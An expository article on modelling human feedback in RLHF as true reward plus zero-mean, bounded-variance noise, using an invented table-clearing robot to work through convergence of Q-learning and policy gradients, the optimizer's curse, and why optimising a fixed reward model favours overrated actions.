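# Noisy human feedback as reward error: what zero-mean, bounded-variance noise does and does not guarantee about performance on the original task

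## What does it mean to treat human feedback as the true reward plus noise?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead has people judge what the agent does and uses their judgements in place of the formula. Much of the early work was on simulated robots and video games, and the release of ChatGPT made the method widely known.

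Human raters make mistakes, for example when they are tired or distracted. The most convenient way to model this in theory is to treat the feedback as the true reward plus a random error that averages to zero and has bounded variance. Errors in the two directions then cancel on average. Whether an agent that learns from noisy feedback does about as well on the task as one that learns from the true reward depends on how the errors enter the training and on what "about as well" means.

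### The agent and its reward

Suppose a household robot clears the dinner table. It can use a tray, stack the plates by hand, or carry the dishes one at a time. The *original reward*, R, defines the task. Here it gives 7 points for using the tray, 6 for stacking, and 4 for carrying dishes one at a time. (All the numbers for the robot are invented, and the results are simple calculations from them.) The robot's *policy*, π, assigns a probability to each action a in each state of the world s. This example has only one state. An untrained robot might choose each method with probability 1/3.

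What the robot should maximise is its *return*, the expected discounted sum of rewards, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, denotes by J. With a subscript for the reward in use, and no fixed end to the task:

J_R(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always uses the tray earns 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70, one that always stacks earns 60, and the untrained robot earns about 56.7. Language models are a simpler case because, as Lambert explains, the prompt is the state, the whole response is usually one action, and the discount drops out.

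Well before language models used human ratings, some systems fed a person's approval signal straight into a reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) instead uses a framework called TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict the trainer's numerical ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The agent does not add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already weighed an action's long-term effects before approving of it. On this view, a rating is an evaluation of the action and cannot substitute for R, whereas putting ratings into the formula for J assumes that it can.

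*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to assign scores that matched their choices, and the agent maximised those scores. Such a network is a *reward model*, a function that engineers fit to human feedback and then use as the reward in training. Christiano and colleagues used one to reduce the cost of feedback, because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can pay people to watch. With the reward model, they needed human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

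A reward model has errors, and a policy that maximises its scores may exploit them. That is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives for the *KL penalty*, a training cost that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy π_ref. Training then maximises

E[r(s,a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

Here r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the products to sum to one. If the untrained policy is the reference, β = 1 and the reward model equals R, then on a single evening the robot has a 70.5% chance of using the tray, a 26% chance of stacking and a 3.5% chance of making single trips.

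Developers usually run more than one *round*, which is a cycle of collecting feedback, updating the reward and retraining the policy. Leading models by 2026 go through many rounds, according to Lambert. Developers often reset the reference policy between rounds too. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the second round's reference is the model that the first round produced, and *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes this reset as common practice. The penalty then keeps the robot close only to its policy from the previous round. With the same scores each time, its use of the tray rises from 70.5% to 88% to 95% over three rounds. If the scores had wrongly favoured single trips, the robot would have shifted towards those just as steadily.

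### The noise model

Call the reward the person would convey if they made no error the *intended guidance*, G, and what the learner actually receives the *feedback reward*, F. The model is

F(s,a) = G(s,a) + ε(s,a), with E[ε(s,a)] = 0 and Var[ε(s,a)] ≤ σ² for every s and a

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model human feedback as the true reward plus zero-mean noise in *M3HF*, a method for teaching teams of agents over several rounds. The general idea is older and extends beyond human raters. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) groups imperfect annotators with faulty sensors and automatic checkers, all of which give the agent a noisy stand-in for a reward it never observes. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) identified zero-mean Gaussian noise as the assumption of previous work and aimed to avoid it.

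G and R need separate letters because a person can accurately report a judgment that differs from the task reward. Someone who hates the rattle of the tray might give it a 5 without making a mistake. Then G is 5 where R is 7, and averaging more ratings would not recover the missing two points. We assume G equals R until the section on the published guarantee, where the difference matters.

The zero-mean condition applies to each state and action separately. A rater who scores the tray a point too high and stacking a point too low violates it, even though the errors average to zero across the two. A rater who adds a point to everything also violates it, but here that does no harm because every policy's return rises by the same 10, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. (Knox and Stone make a similar observation about TAMER, where the agent's policy depends only on how the predicted ratings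 rank the actions.) Errors on a coarse scale can also fail to average to zero. A "like" is 0 or 1, so an error can only lower the score of a response that deserves a like and only raise the score of one that doesn't. *CleanRM* (2026) models likes and clicks this way, with error rates that vary from item to item.

But the condition permits very lopsided errors. Suppose the rater scores trips one point too low on four evenings out of five and four points too high on the fifth. The error averages zero and its variance is 4. If every trip deserves a 4, the robot receives 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, which average to the correct score although no single rating is correct.

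The variance condition puts a single upper limit on the noise variance across all states and actions. It excludes errors with infinite variance and raters whose error variance grows without limit as situations become more unusual. But the noise need not follow a normal distribution or have the same variance everywhere. Even heavy-tailed noise, whose extreme values are much more likely than under a normal distribution, can satisfy the condition.

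Many systems collect comparisons instead of ratings, and the model can cover these if we assume the rater silently scores both options, with noise, and picks the higher. The simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) generate preference labels this way. If the errors on the two scores are independent, each with standard deviation σ, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2·σ. With σ = 2 and normal errors, the rater prefers stacking to the tray 36% of the time, and single trips to the tray 14% of the time. The chance of a mistake approaches zero as the true gap widens. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that their contractors had a 10% chance of answering at random, however obvious the right answer was, so some mistakes remain even when the gap is wide.

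### Redrawn noise and fixed noise

Neither condition restricts how the error in one rating relates to the error in the next, and the whole hopeful argument turns on that.

Suppose the person scores each evening's work afresh, and the robot learns from each score as it comes. The noise is then *redrawn*, meaning that each rating of a state and action has a new error. With σ = 2, the average of 100 independent ratings of the tray has a standard deviation of only 0.2 around the true 7. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) state the assumption exactly: the errors are independent draws from one distribution with zero mean and finite variance, and each draw is independent of the states and actions up to that point.

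Now suppose the person rates each method only once. The tray gets 5, stacking 7 and single trips 3.5, so the errors are −2, +1 and −0.5. An engineer writes these three ratings into a reward function, and the robot practises against it for a thousand simulated evenings. It learns to stack, and more practice only reinforces that choice. This is *fixed* noise, which is drawn once and built into the reward that the agent optimises.

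Both cases satisfy the two conditions with σ² = 4. The conditions describe the distribution the error is drawn from, but the robot with the fixed reward only ever sees one draw. Timor and colleagues also study a reward with an added bias function b(s,a), and they show that averaging over more trajectories does not remove the error that b puts into the learning signal. They contrast this with zero-mean noise, but a zero-mean error that is drawn once and then kept fixed becomes such a function b for the learner.

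Repetition makes the difference between independent and frozen errors larger. If the robot uses the tray every evening, again with γ = 0.9 and σ = 2, fresh, independent errors partly cancel, and the error in the total has a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − γ²), about 4.6. A frozen error ε recurs every evening and accumulates to ε/(1 − γ), which has a standard deviation of 20, twice the difference of 10 between the tray and stacking.

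Practical RLHF tends towards the fixed case because reward models exist to save human time. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, for example, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used simulated raters to score 10,000 short stretches of behaviour from 1 to 10, added noise from a truncated Gaussian centred on zero, fitted a reward model by least squares, and trained agents against that one model. (They caution that real feedback may also be biased.) Fitting the model to many similar stretches averages out some of the error, but the rest stays in place for the remainder of training.

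Some algorithms involve both fresh noise and a temporarily fixed error. In one from *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), each iteration adds a new noisy rating, the learner refits its reward estimate to all the ratings so far, and the policy then maximises that estimate plus an exploration bonus. The estimate's error is fixed while the policy optimises against it, but new ratings can reduce the error between iterations.

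### What "performance holds up" can mean

Write π₀ for the *starting policy*, the one before any human feedback, π_k for the policy after k rounds, and π* for the best policy under R. At least four different claims go by the name of robustness to noise, all about return under the original reward:

1. *Optimality in the limit*: as training continues without end, J_R(π_k) approaches J_R(π*).
2. *No expected loss*: E[J_R(π_k)] ≥ J_R(π₀) for every k, where the average runs over the noise and any randomness in training.
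3. *No loss in any round*: with probability at least 1 − δ, J_R(π_{k+1}) ≥ J_R(π_k) for all rounds at once, where δ is a small number fixed in advance.
4. *Bounded total loss*: the shortfalls against some comparison policy, added up over the rounds, stay under a stated ceiling, which may grow with the number of rounds.

One of these guarantees can easily hold without another. Suppose a robot always stacks, with a return of 60, and one round of feedback moves it to the tray (return 70) with probability 0.9 and to single trips (return 40) with probability 0.1. Its expected return rises to 67, so there is no expected loss, but one household in ten sees its robot's return fall by a third. A guarantee for each round separately is also weaker than one for all rounds at once. If each round carries an independent 5% chance of a fall, the chance of at least one fall in twenty rounds is 64%. A robot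 that becomes optimal in the limit may still break any number of dishes along the way. Its total shortfall may even be infinite, since a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√k goes to zero but its sum over the rounds grows without limit.

### The choice of comparison

A guarantee that noisy feedback won't lower performance is weak if the baseline policy performs poorly. In the robot example with one frozen rating per method, suppose the robot always uses the highest-rated method. With independent normal errors and σ = 2, it settles on the tray 59% of the time, on stacking 33% and on single trips 8%, for an expected return of about 64.4. This is higher than the untrained robot's 56.7, but if the robot already used the tray before anyone rated it, the same feedback lowers its return by 5.6 points on average.

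Classic reinforcement learning naturally starts from an untrained policy, so "no worse than before" is a weak guarantee. The same guarantee is much stronger for language models, which are already pretrained and capable when RLHF begins.

Another candidate is the policy that training on R alone would have produced. Comparing against it isolates what the feedback added or took away. In the table-clearing task, R is easy to learn from, and that policy earns 70. Where R is sparse, such as a single point once the table is bare, training on R alone may make no progress, and even poor feedback might beat it. Christiano and colleagues used this comparison where they could. They aimed to do nearly as well as reinforcement learning on the real reward, and on some tasks human feedback did better. They suggest that people's judgements gave the agent a better-shaped reward, one that is easier to learn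 from along the way.

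## If the noise is redrawn at every step, does learning still find the best policy?

In small problems, learning still finds the best policy in the long run. When the robot keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, never stops trying any of them, and gives new ratings less and less weight, its estimates converge to the correct values if the noise has zero mean and bounded variance. This result comes from *stochastic approximation*, which finds an unknown quantity from noisy measurements by making many small corrections.

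### Why small corrections cancel the noise

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who can set a level x and observe a response y. The average response rises with x, but the experimenter doesn't know how, and wants the level at which it equals a target m. One use they had in mind was dose testing, where the only data are whether each subject responded. Their procedure is

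x_{n+1} = x_n + α_n (m − y_n)

The experimenter lowers the level a little if the response comes out too high and raises it a little if the response comes out too low. The *step size* α_n sets how much the level changes.

The robot can estimate the value of the tray in the same way. Call its estimate after n ratings Q_n, and let it move towards each new rating F_n:

Q_{n+1} = Q_n + α_n (F_n − Q_n)

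With α_n equal to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, this is just the average of the ratings so far. To see what the noise does, write e_n = Q_n − 7 for the error in the estimate. Since F_n = 7 + ε_n, the new error is (1 − α_n)e_n + α_n ε_n. Squaring and averaging gives

E[e_{n+1}²] ≤ (1 − α_n)² E[e_n²] + α_n² σ²

The square also contains the product of the old error e_n and the new noise ε_n. This product averages to zero because e_n depends only on past ratings and ε_n has mean zero whatever those ratings were. If the noise were fixed, ε_n would be the same at every step, the product would not average to zero, and the estimate would settle on the wrong value.

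The modern form of the theorem requires step sizes α_n that satisfy Σα_n = ∞ and Σα_n² < ∞, as 1/n does. The first condition ensures that the corrections can cover any distance. If the steps shrink too fast, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., half of the initial error remains forever, and a robot that starts with an estimate of 0 ends up at 3.5 on average instead of 7. The second condition limits the total noise, since each rating adds at most α_n²σ² to the expected squared error.

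Robbins and Monro assumed that every response lies within fixed limits. This excludes normally distributed errors in human ratings, which have no upper or lower limit. They did not know whether bounded variance would be enough, but later work showed that it is.

For the noise to cancel, the next error must also average to zero *given everything that has happened so far*, which is slightly more than the noise model's two conditions require. A rater who has been harsh all evening will probably be harsh on the next rating too, which violates this requirement even if harsh and generous evenings balance out over the year.

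### Q-learning

When the robot's choices affect later evenings, it needs to know more than the immediate reward of each action. *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q*(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ]

where s′ is the next state. In the table-clearing task with γ = 0.9, Q* is 70 for the tray, 69 for stacking (6 tonight plus 0.9 × 70) and 67 for single trips. After each evening the robot updates its estimate for the action it took:

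Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ F(s,a) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

*On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) describes Q-learning as a noisy form of value iteration. Value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly and requires the average rewards and the transition probabilities. Q-learning instead uses a single observed reward and next state for each update.

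Their proof depends on two facts about the quantity in square brackets. First, it is on average closer to the correct value than the current estimates are. If γ is 0.9 and every estimate is within 10 points of its correct value, the quantity's average is within 9, because γ shrinks the error in the future part and the reward part has no error on average. Second, its variance can grow with the estimates, but no faster than the square of their error. Jaakkola and colleagues proved that any process with these properties converges with probability one under the step-size conditions. For the reward itself, they needed only bounded variance.

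Watkins and Dayan had already proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges for bounded rewards, and in 1994 Tsitsiklis analysed it as a stochastic approximation in which table entries can update at different times. In all these results, only the mean reward affects the limit. The lopsided rater who scores single trips 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8 eventually leads the robot to the same estimates as one who always gives 4. Since there are finitely many states and actions, the estimates eventually become accurate enough that the highest one in each state always belongs to a best action. But the robot can't tell from its ratings when it has reached that point.

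Convergence also requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. Suppose it tries each method once and then always uses the one with the highest average rating. The tray happens to get 4.5 and stacking 6.5. Stacking's average drifts towards 6, so the robot will probably never use the tray again. The noise in the tray's one unlucky rating is then effectively fixed, even though stacking's noise is still redrawn. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring infinitely many tries may seem strong, but point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition.

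### Policy gradients

A table becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. *Policy-gradient* methods instead adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly. They estimate the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change in θ raises the return fastest, and take a step in that direction. The simplest method, REINFORCE, runs the current policy for K independent trajectories of H steps each and computes

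ĝ = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_t γ^t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) Ĝ_t

where Ĝ_t is the discounted sum of the ratings from step t onwards. Actions that precede high ratings become more likely.

Timor and colleagues analysed REINFORCE with redrawn noise of variance σ². They found that the noise leaves the estimate unbiased, so E[ĝ] = ∇J, and that

Var[ĝ] ≤ Var₀[ĝ] + σ²HW² / (K(1 − γ)²)

Here Var is the sum of the variances of ĝ's coordinates, and Var₀ is its value with perfect ratings. W² is the expected value of the largest ‖∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)‖² along a trajectory, which measures how strongly a single action can affect the parameters.

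The proof holds the trajectory fixed and averages over the noise. Each Ĝ_t is the correct sum plus a discounted sum of errors, and those errors average to zero, so they don't bias the gradient estimate. The multiplier on each error has length at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest ‖∇log π_θ‖ in the trajectory. In the variance, products of two different errors average to zero, which leaves one squared term for each of the H steps, and averaging over K trajectories divides the total by K. The proof assumes that a rating doesn't change what happens later in the same trajectory, so it doesn't cover a robot that reacts to a bad score halfway through the evening.

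Timor and colleagues omit the factor γ^t from their estimator. Without it, the estimate can be biased for the discounted return when a trajectory has more than one step, even if the ratings are perfect. With the factor restored, as above, the conclusion about noise holds and the bound is unchanged.

Suppose we treat each evening separately, so there are no later steps to discount, and an untrained robot has one adjustable preference score per method. The policy turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The true gradient has length 0.72, and W² is 2/3. With σ = 2, rating noise adds a variance of 2.67/K. The corresponding standard deviation is 1.63 after one evening, more than twice the length of the gradient, and 0.16 after a hundred. The robot's random choice of method adds a variance of 21.9/K even when the ratings are perfect. Subtracting the average reward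 of 5.67 from each rating, a common refinement, reduces this to 0.52/K but leaves the variance from rating noise unchanged.

An unbiased gradient does not by itself lead to the best policy. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, explain that the return can have many local peaks as a function of θ, so a local optimum is the most one can generally expect. The standard guarantee for REINFORCE is weaker. It promises only a point where the gradient's length is at most some tolerance τ, after on the order of τ⁻⁴ trajectories, so halving the tolerance takes about 16 times as many. This result requires the gradient estimate to have bounded variance, a condition that still holds under the bound from Timor and colleagues. Zero-mean noise therefore slows the search but does not change the exponent in the number of trajectories.

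A systematic error b(s,a) survives the averaging, and Timor and colleagues work out its exact cost. The expected squared error of the gradient estimate is

Var[ĝ₁]/K + ‖∇B‖²

where ĝ₁ is the estimate from a single trajectory and B is the expected discounted sum of b along a trajectory. Only the first term shrinks as K grows. If the rater always gives the tray 5 because of its rattle, the untrained robot's average gradient no longer favours the tray at all. It moves probability from single trips to stacking, however many evenings it averages over.

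### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Since zero-mean noise only adds variance, a developer can compensate for poor ratings by buying more of them. Timor and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile. Let c be the cost of rating one trajectory and σ²(c) the noise variance at that price. A budget of M then pays for K = M/c trajectories, and the noise term in the bound is proportional to

Φ(c) = c · σ²(c)

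The best buy is the one with the lowest Φ. If a student charges 1 per trajectory with a variance of 4 and an expert charges 3 with a variance of 1, then Φ is 4 for the student and 3 for the expert, so the expert is the better buy. If the expert charged 5, the student would be the better buy.

When variance falls as a power of price, σ²(c) = A/c^p, the rule selects the most expensive ratings if p is above 1 and the cheapest if p is below 1. Averaging several independent raters gives p = 1, because three raters cost three times as much and cut the variance to a third. The noise term is then the same whether three people rate one evening or one person rates three evenings. But rating three evenings also reduces the variance from the robot's random choices, so it is better if running the robot is free. Timor and colleagues count only the cost of ratings in the budget, but extra evenings may be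 expensive if the robot breaks dishes while exploring. The rule also assumes that cheap ratings are no more biased than expensive ones.

### What happens before the limit

Performance can fall during learning even when a theorem guarantees convergence. Suppose the robot already uses the tray, then collects ten independent ratings of each method and switches to whichever has the highest average. With normal errors and σ = 2, there is a 13% chance that stacking gets a higher average than the tray. With a hundred ratings each, the chance is about 0.02%. A robot that switched to stacking would eventually return to the tray if it kept collecting ratings, but the household would have the worse policy until then.

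Q-learning also tends to overestimate values early in training, because its update uses the highest estimated value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If three methods are all worth 6 and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate averages 7.7. Thrun and Schwartz described this overestimation in 1993. If the estimates converge, the excess is temporary, and after a hundred ratings of each method it averages only 0.17. Until then, Q-learning can pass the excess from one state to another. An equal excess in every state wouldn't change the ranking of actions, but the excess is larger in states with noisier ratings or more options, so the robot may go out of its way to reach them. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) reduces the overestimation by using one set of estimates to choose the action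 and another to value it.

In practice, developers often keep the step size constant, which lets the learner adapt if the task or the raters change. This violates the condition that Σα_n² is finite, so the noise never dies out. For an estimate of a mean reward with noise variance σ², the error variance V settles where one more update leaves it unchanged:

V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ², so V = ασ²/(2 − α)

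With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.23. If two actions differ by 0.2 and their estimates have independent normal errors, the robot ranks them wrongly about 27% of the time, however long it trains. The average loss in reward is small, about 0.05 per choice, because the actions are close in value. For the tray and stacking, with a gap of 1 and σ = 2, it ranks them wrongly 6% of the time.

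The fluctuations also leave a lasting bias in Q-learning, because the max selects estimates that happen to be high. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) reduces this bias by running the algorithm with step sizes α and 2α, averaging the later estimates from each run, and subtracting the second average from twice the first. Because the bias is roughly proportional to the step size, this cancels most of it and lowers its square from order α² to roughly α⁴.

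### How long convergence takes

Recent work puts rates on the convergence. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, report that after T steps the error of standard Q-learning is of order 1/√T with high probability, but that earlier results assumed deterministic rewards or noise with light tails. They obtain nearly the same rate when the noise has only a finite variance. Their algorithm replaces each single rating with a trimmed average of past ratings, so the guarantee does not apply to standard Q-learning. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the error is proportional to

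s / ( λ^{3/2} (1 − γ)^{5/2} √T )

where s is the larger of the bounds on the mean reward and on the noise's standard deviation, and λ is the share of steps spent on the least-visited state and action. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data requirement by 100,000, and making the rarest action ten times rarer multiplies it by 1,000. These are upper bounds, so actual learning may be much faster.

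Maity and Mitra prove that if a share q of the ratings can be arbitrary, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times σ√q/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data. With q = 1%, σ = 2 and γ = 0.9, this bound is the constant times 2 points, while the values of the tray and stacking differ by only 1 point. Occasional departures from zero-mean noise can therefore matter more than a lot of noise that averages out.

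In a follow-up, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) collect a batch of ratings before each update. The number of updates needed grows only with the logarithm of T, and the bound depends less on the rarest action. Batching resembles the rounds in RLHF, except that every update uses fresh ratings.

*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) gives a bound on the squared error in the estimates that falls roughly as 1/k after k steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds simultaneously at every step after a chosen point, which is stronger than a separate guarantee for each step. Because it limits only the error in the estimates, the return can still dip from one step to the next. The theorem also doesn't include separately sampled reward noise.

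All of these Q-learning rates are for the tabular setting, so the results do not carry over directly to the neural networks used in modern RLHF. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning lacks global convergence guarantees outside that setting, and that algorithms can settle on a poor policy without visible signs of trouble.

### Which guarantee redrawn noise provides

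Under the conditions above, tabular Q-learning with redrawn noise is guaranteed to be optimal in the limit, which is the first of the four claims about performance. The second and third claims are not guaranteed. The robot that starts with the tray already has the best possible policy, so any chance of switching to stacking lowers its expected return and may cause a loss in some round.

The fourth claim, bounded total loss, depends on how the robot explores. If it picks a method at random on a tenth of evenings forever, it loses an average of 0.13 points per evening even after its estimates are perfect, or 133 points over a thousand evenings. If it instead explores with probability 1/k on evening k, it still tries every method infinitely often, because Σ1/k is infinite, and it loses only about 10 points to exploration over those thousand evenings. But each method then gets only two or three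 random trials in that time, so a robot that had underrated the tray could take years to find out.

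## What happens when one noisy reward is fixed and then optimised?

When the noise is fixed, an agent tends to choose actions whose ratings happen to be too high, which is called the *selection effect*. Although each action's error averages to zero over all the ratings a person might have given, the chosen action's error averages to more than zero. The agent may therefore perform worse on the original task than it did before the feedback.

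### Why the errors no longer cancel

A policy's return is a sum of rewards, so its return under the feedback reward F has two parts:

J_F(π) = J_R(π) + J_ε(π)

Here J_ε(π) is the expected discounted sum of the errors in the rewards that the policy collects. For a policy that doesn't depend on the ratings, such as "always stack", J_ε averages to zero. But the policy π̂ that maximises J_F depends on the errors, so maximising J_F isn't necessarily the same, on average, as maximising J_R.

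Since π̂ has the highest return under F, it does at least as well there as the best policy π*:

J_R(π̂) + J_ε(π̂) ≥ J_R(π*) + J_ε(π*)

Rearranging gives a limit on how far π̂ falls short on the original task:

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ J_ε(π̂) − J_ε(π*)

Now average over the noise. The best policy depends only on R, so J_ε(π*) averages to zero, which leaves

E[ J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ] ≤ E[ J_ε(π̂) ]

The left side can't be negative, because no policy beats π* under R. So if the noise causes an average loss, the chosen policy's average error must be positive and at least as large as that loss.

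When the robot has one rating for each method, with normal errors and σ = 2, the highest of its three ratings averages 7.79, but the method with that rating is worth only 6.44 on average. The chosen method is therefore overrated by an average of 1.35, and choosing it loses an average of 0.56 compared with always using the tray. With γ = 0.9, the robot's lifetime return averages about 78 according to the frozen ratings, compared with the 64.4 we calculated earlier for the original task.

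### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis. When a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that follows the same steps as the argument above, with options in place of policies.

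The lecture notes also reproduce Smith and Winkler's examples. When ten options have the same true value and independent normal errors, the highest estimate exceeds that value by 1.54 standard deviations on average. Because all the options are equally good, the decision maker is disappointed but loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest estimate.

Loss becomes possible once the options differ in true value. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects a simulation that had understated the disappointment. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations instead of the 0.22 first reported. By a simple calculation, the expected loss from sometimes picking a worse option is about 0.32 standard deviations.

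Errors do less harm when the options share them. In another of the examples, two equally good options each get an estimate that is too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks one that is. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears.

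### When noisy feedback makes a policy worse

As in the robot example, whether the selection effect lowers performance depends on the starting policy. The number of actions also matters. Suppose that one action is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Each action gets one score with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, and the agent always takes the action with the highest score. We calculated the following averages for this invented example:

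| Number of actions | Score of the chosen action | Original reward of the chosen action | Original reward of a uniformly random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In every row, an agent that started by choosing at random gains from the feedback. But an agent that already took the best action loses 0.24 with two actions, 0.66 with ten and 0.92 with a hundred. As the number of actions grows, the noisy reward of the chosen action rises while its true reward falls.

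When the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, choosing the action with the highest noisy reward is on average at least as good as choosing uniformly at random. Suppose a worse action has the highest noisy reward. If it swapped errors with a better action, the better action would have the highest noisy reward instead. The swapped errors are equally likely, so better actions are at least as likely to be chosen as worse ones.

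This argument fails if the errors have different distributions. Suppose a good action always gets its correct score of 1, while a bad action worth 0 gets 1.1 with probability 0.9 and −9.9 with probability 0.1. The bad action's error has a mean of zero and a variance of 10.89, so it meets both conditions of the model. If each action is scored once and the agent always picks the higher score, it has a 90% chance of ending up with the bad action. Its expected true reward is then 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an untrained policy that chooses at random.

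Averaging enough independent scores of the bad action would make this mistake rare. With ten scores, a single −9.9 pulls the average below 1, so the agent chooses wrongly only if all ten are 1.1, which happens 35% of the time. With 44 scores, the chance is about 1%. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) describes an earlier result about options with a single observation each. If the zero-mean noise can differ between options, picking the option with the highest observation can lead to arbitrarily large regret (the expected shortfall from the best option), even with only two options.

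An agent that considers one change at a time also has this problem if it accepts changes based on their measured effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that lowers performance by e, measured with a normal error of standard deviation e. The change looks like an improvement only 16% of the time, but in those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average, and each time the agent accepts such a change, performance falls by e.

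### How much of a high score is real

If we know how much the true rewards vary between options, we can estimate how much of a high score comes from the noise. Suppose that R varies normally across options with mean zero and variance σ_R², and that each score adds an independent normal error with variance σ². Then the average true reward of an option with score x is

E[ R | F = x ] = x · σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ²)

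If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, on average half of an option's score is true reward. An option that scores 4 therefore has an expected true reward of 2.

The formula also shows that selection can still be useful. With both variances equal to 1, the best-scoring of 10 options has an average score of 2.18 and an average true reward of 1.09. For 100 options, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. The gap between score and true reward grows with the number of options, but the true reward also grows. It declines in the earlier table because each additional action there is worth nothing, whereas here some of the additional options are very good.

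The option with the highest score is still the best choice when the noise variance is the same for every option, but it may not be when the variances differ. With σ_R² = 1, an option that scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 is worth 1.6 on average, while one that scores 3 with a noise variance of 4 is worth 0.6.

Smith and Winkler recommend a correction of this kind, in which the decision maker combines each estimate with a prior estimate of the option's value and chooses the option with the highest result. They show that this removes the expected disappointment. But Ben-Haim points out that the decision maker has to get the necessary probability distributions from somewhere. Nobody has a reliable prior for the quality of every possible language model response.

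Fresh data can also show how much of an estimated gain is real. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes evaluating a policy on outcomes the optimiser never saw, so the selection doesn't bias the estimate. This evaluation can show that a policy is bad, but the developer still has to find a better one.

### Why reward models have large errors in the wrong places

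Fitting a reward model to many ratings averages out some of the noise, but this helps most for actions with many ratings. The ratings usually come from the starting policy's behaviour, so the scores are most accurate for actions the agent already takes. As the agent learns to act differently, it moves towards actions with fewer ratings and larger errors.

Suppose the robot uses the tray, which is worth 7 points, on 99% of evenings. On the rest, it tries one of 1,000 odd ways of clearing the table, such as gathering everything up in the tablecloth, each worth 3 points. The tray has 99,000 ratings and each odd method has one, all with independent normal errors and σ = 2. If the reward model stores the average rating of each method, its root-mean-square error over the data is typically 0.2 points. But the highest of the 1,000 single ratings averages about 9.5, so the robot almost certainly ends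 up with an odd method and loses 4 points an evening.

A reward model can therefore have a low average error and still lead to a bad policy, because the average weights each action by how often it occurs in the data. If the average absolute error is η, the error for an action that makes up a share p of the data can be as large as η/p. When every action makes up at least a share p, the derivation above limits the loss to 2η/p, but in this example p is only 0.00001. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) examines the gap between low training error and high regret.

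The same thing can happen without noisy ratings if the model has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a straight-line model is accurate on data from randomly assigned treatments but predicts the best outcome for the largest treatment, whose actual outcome is zero. Splitting the data into separate samples doesn't correct this error.

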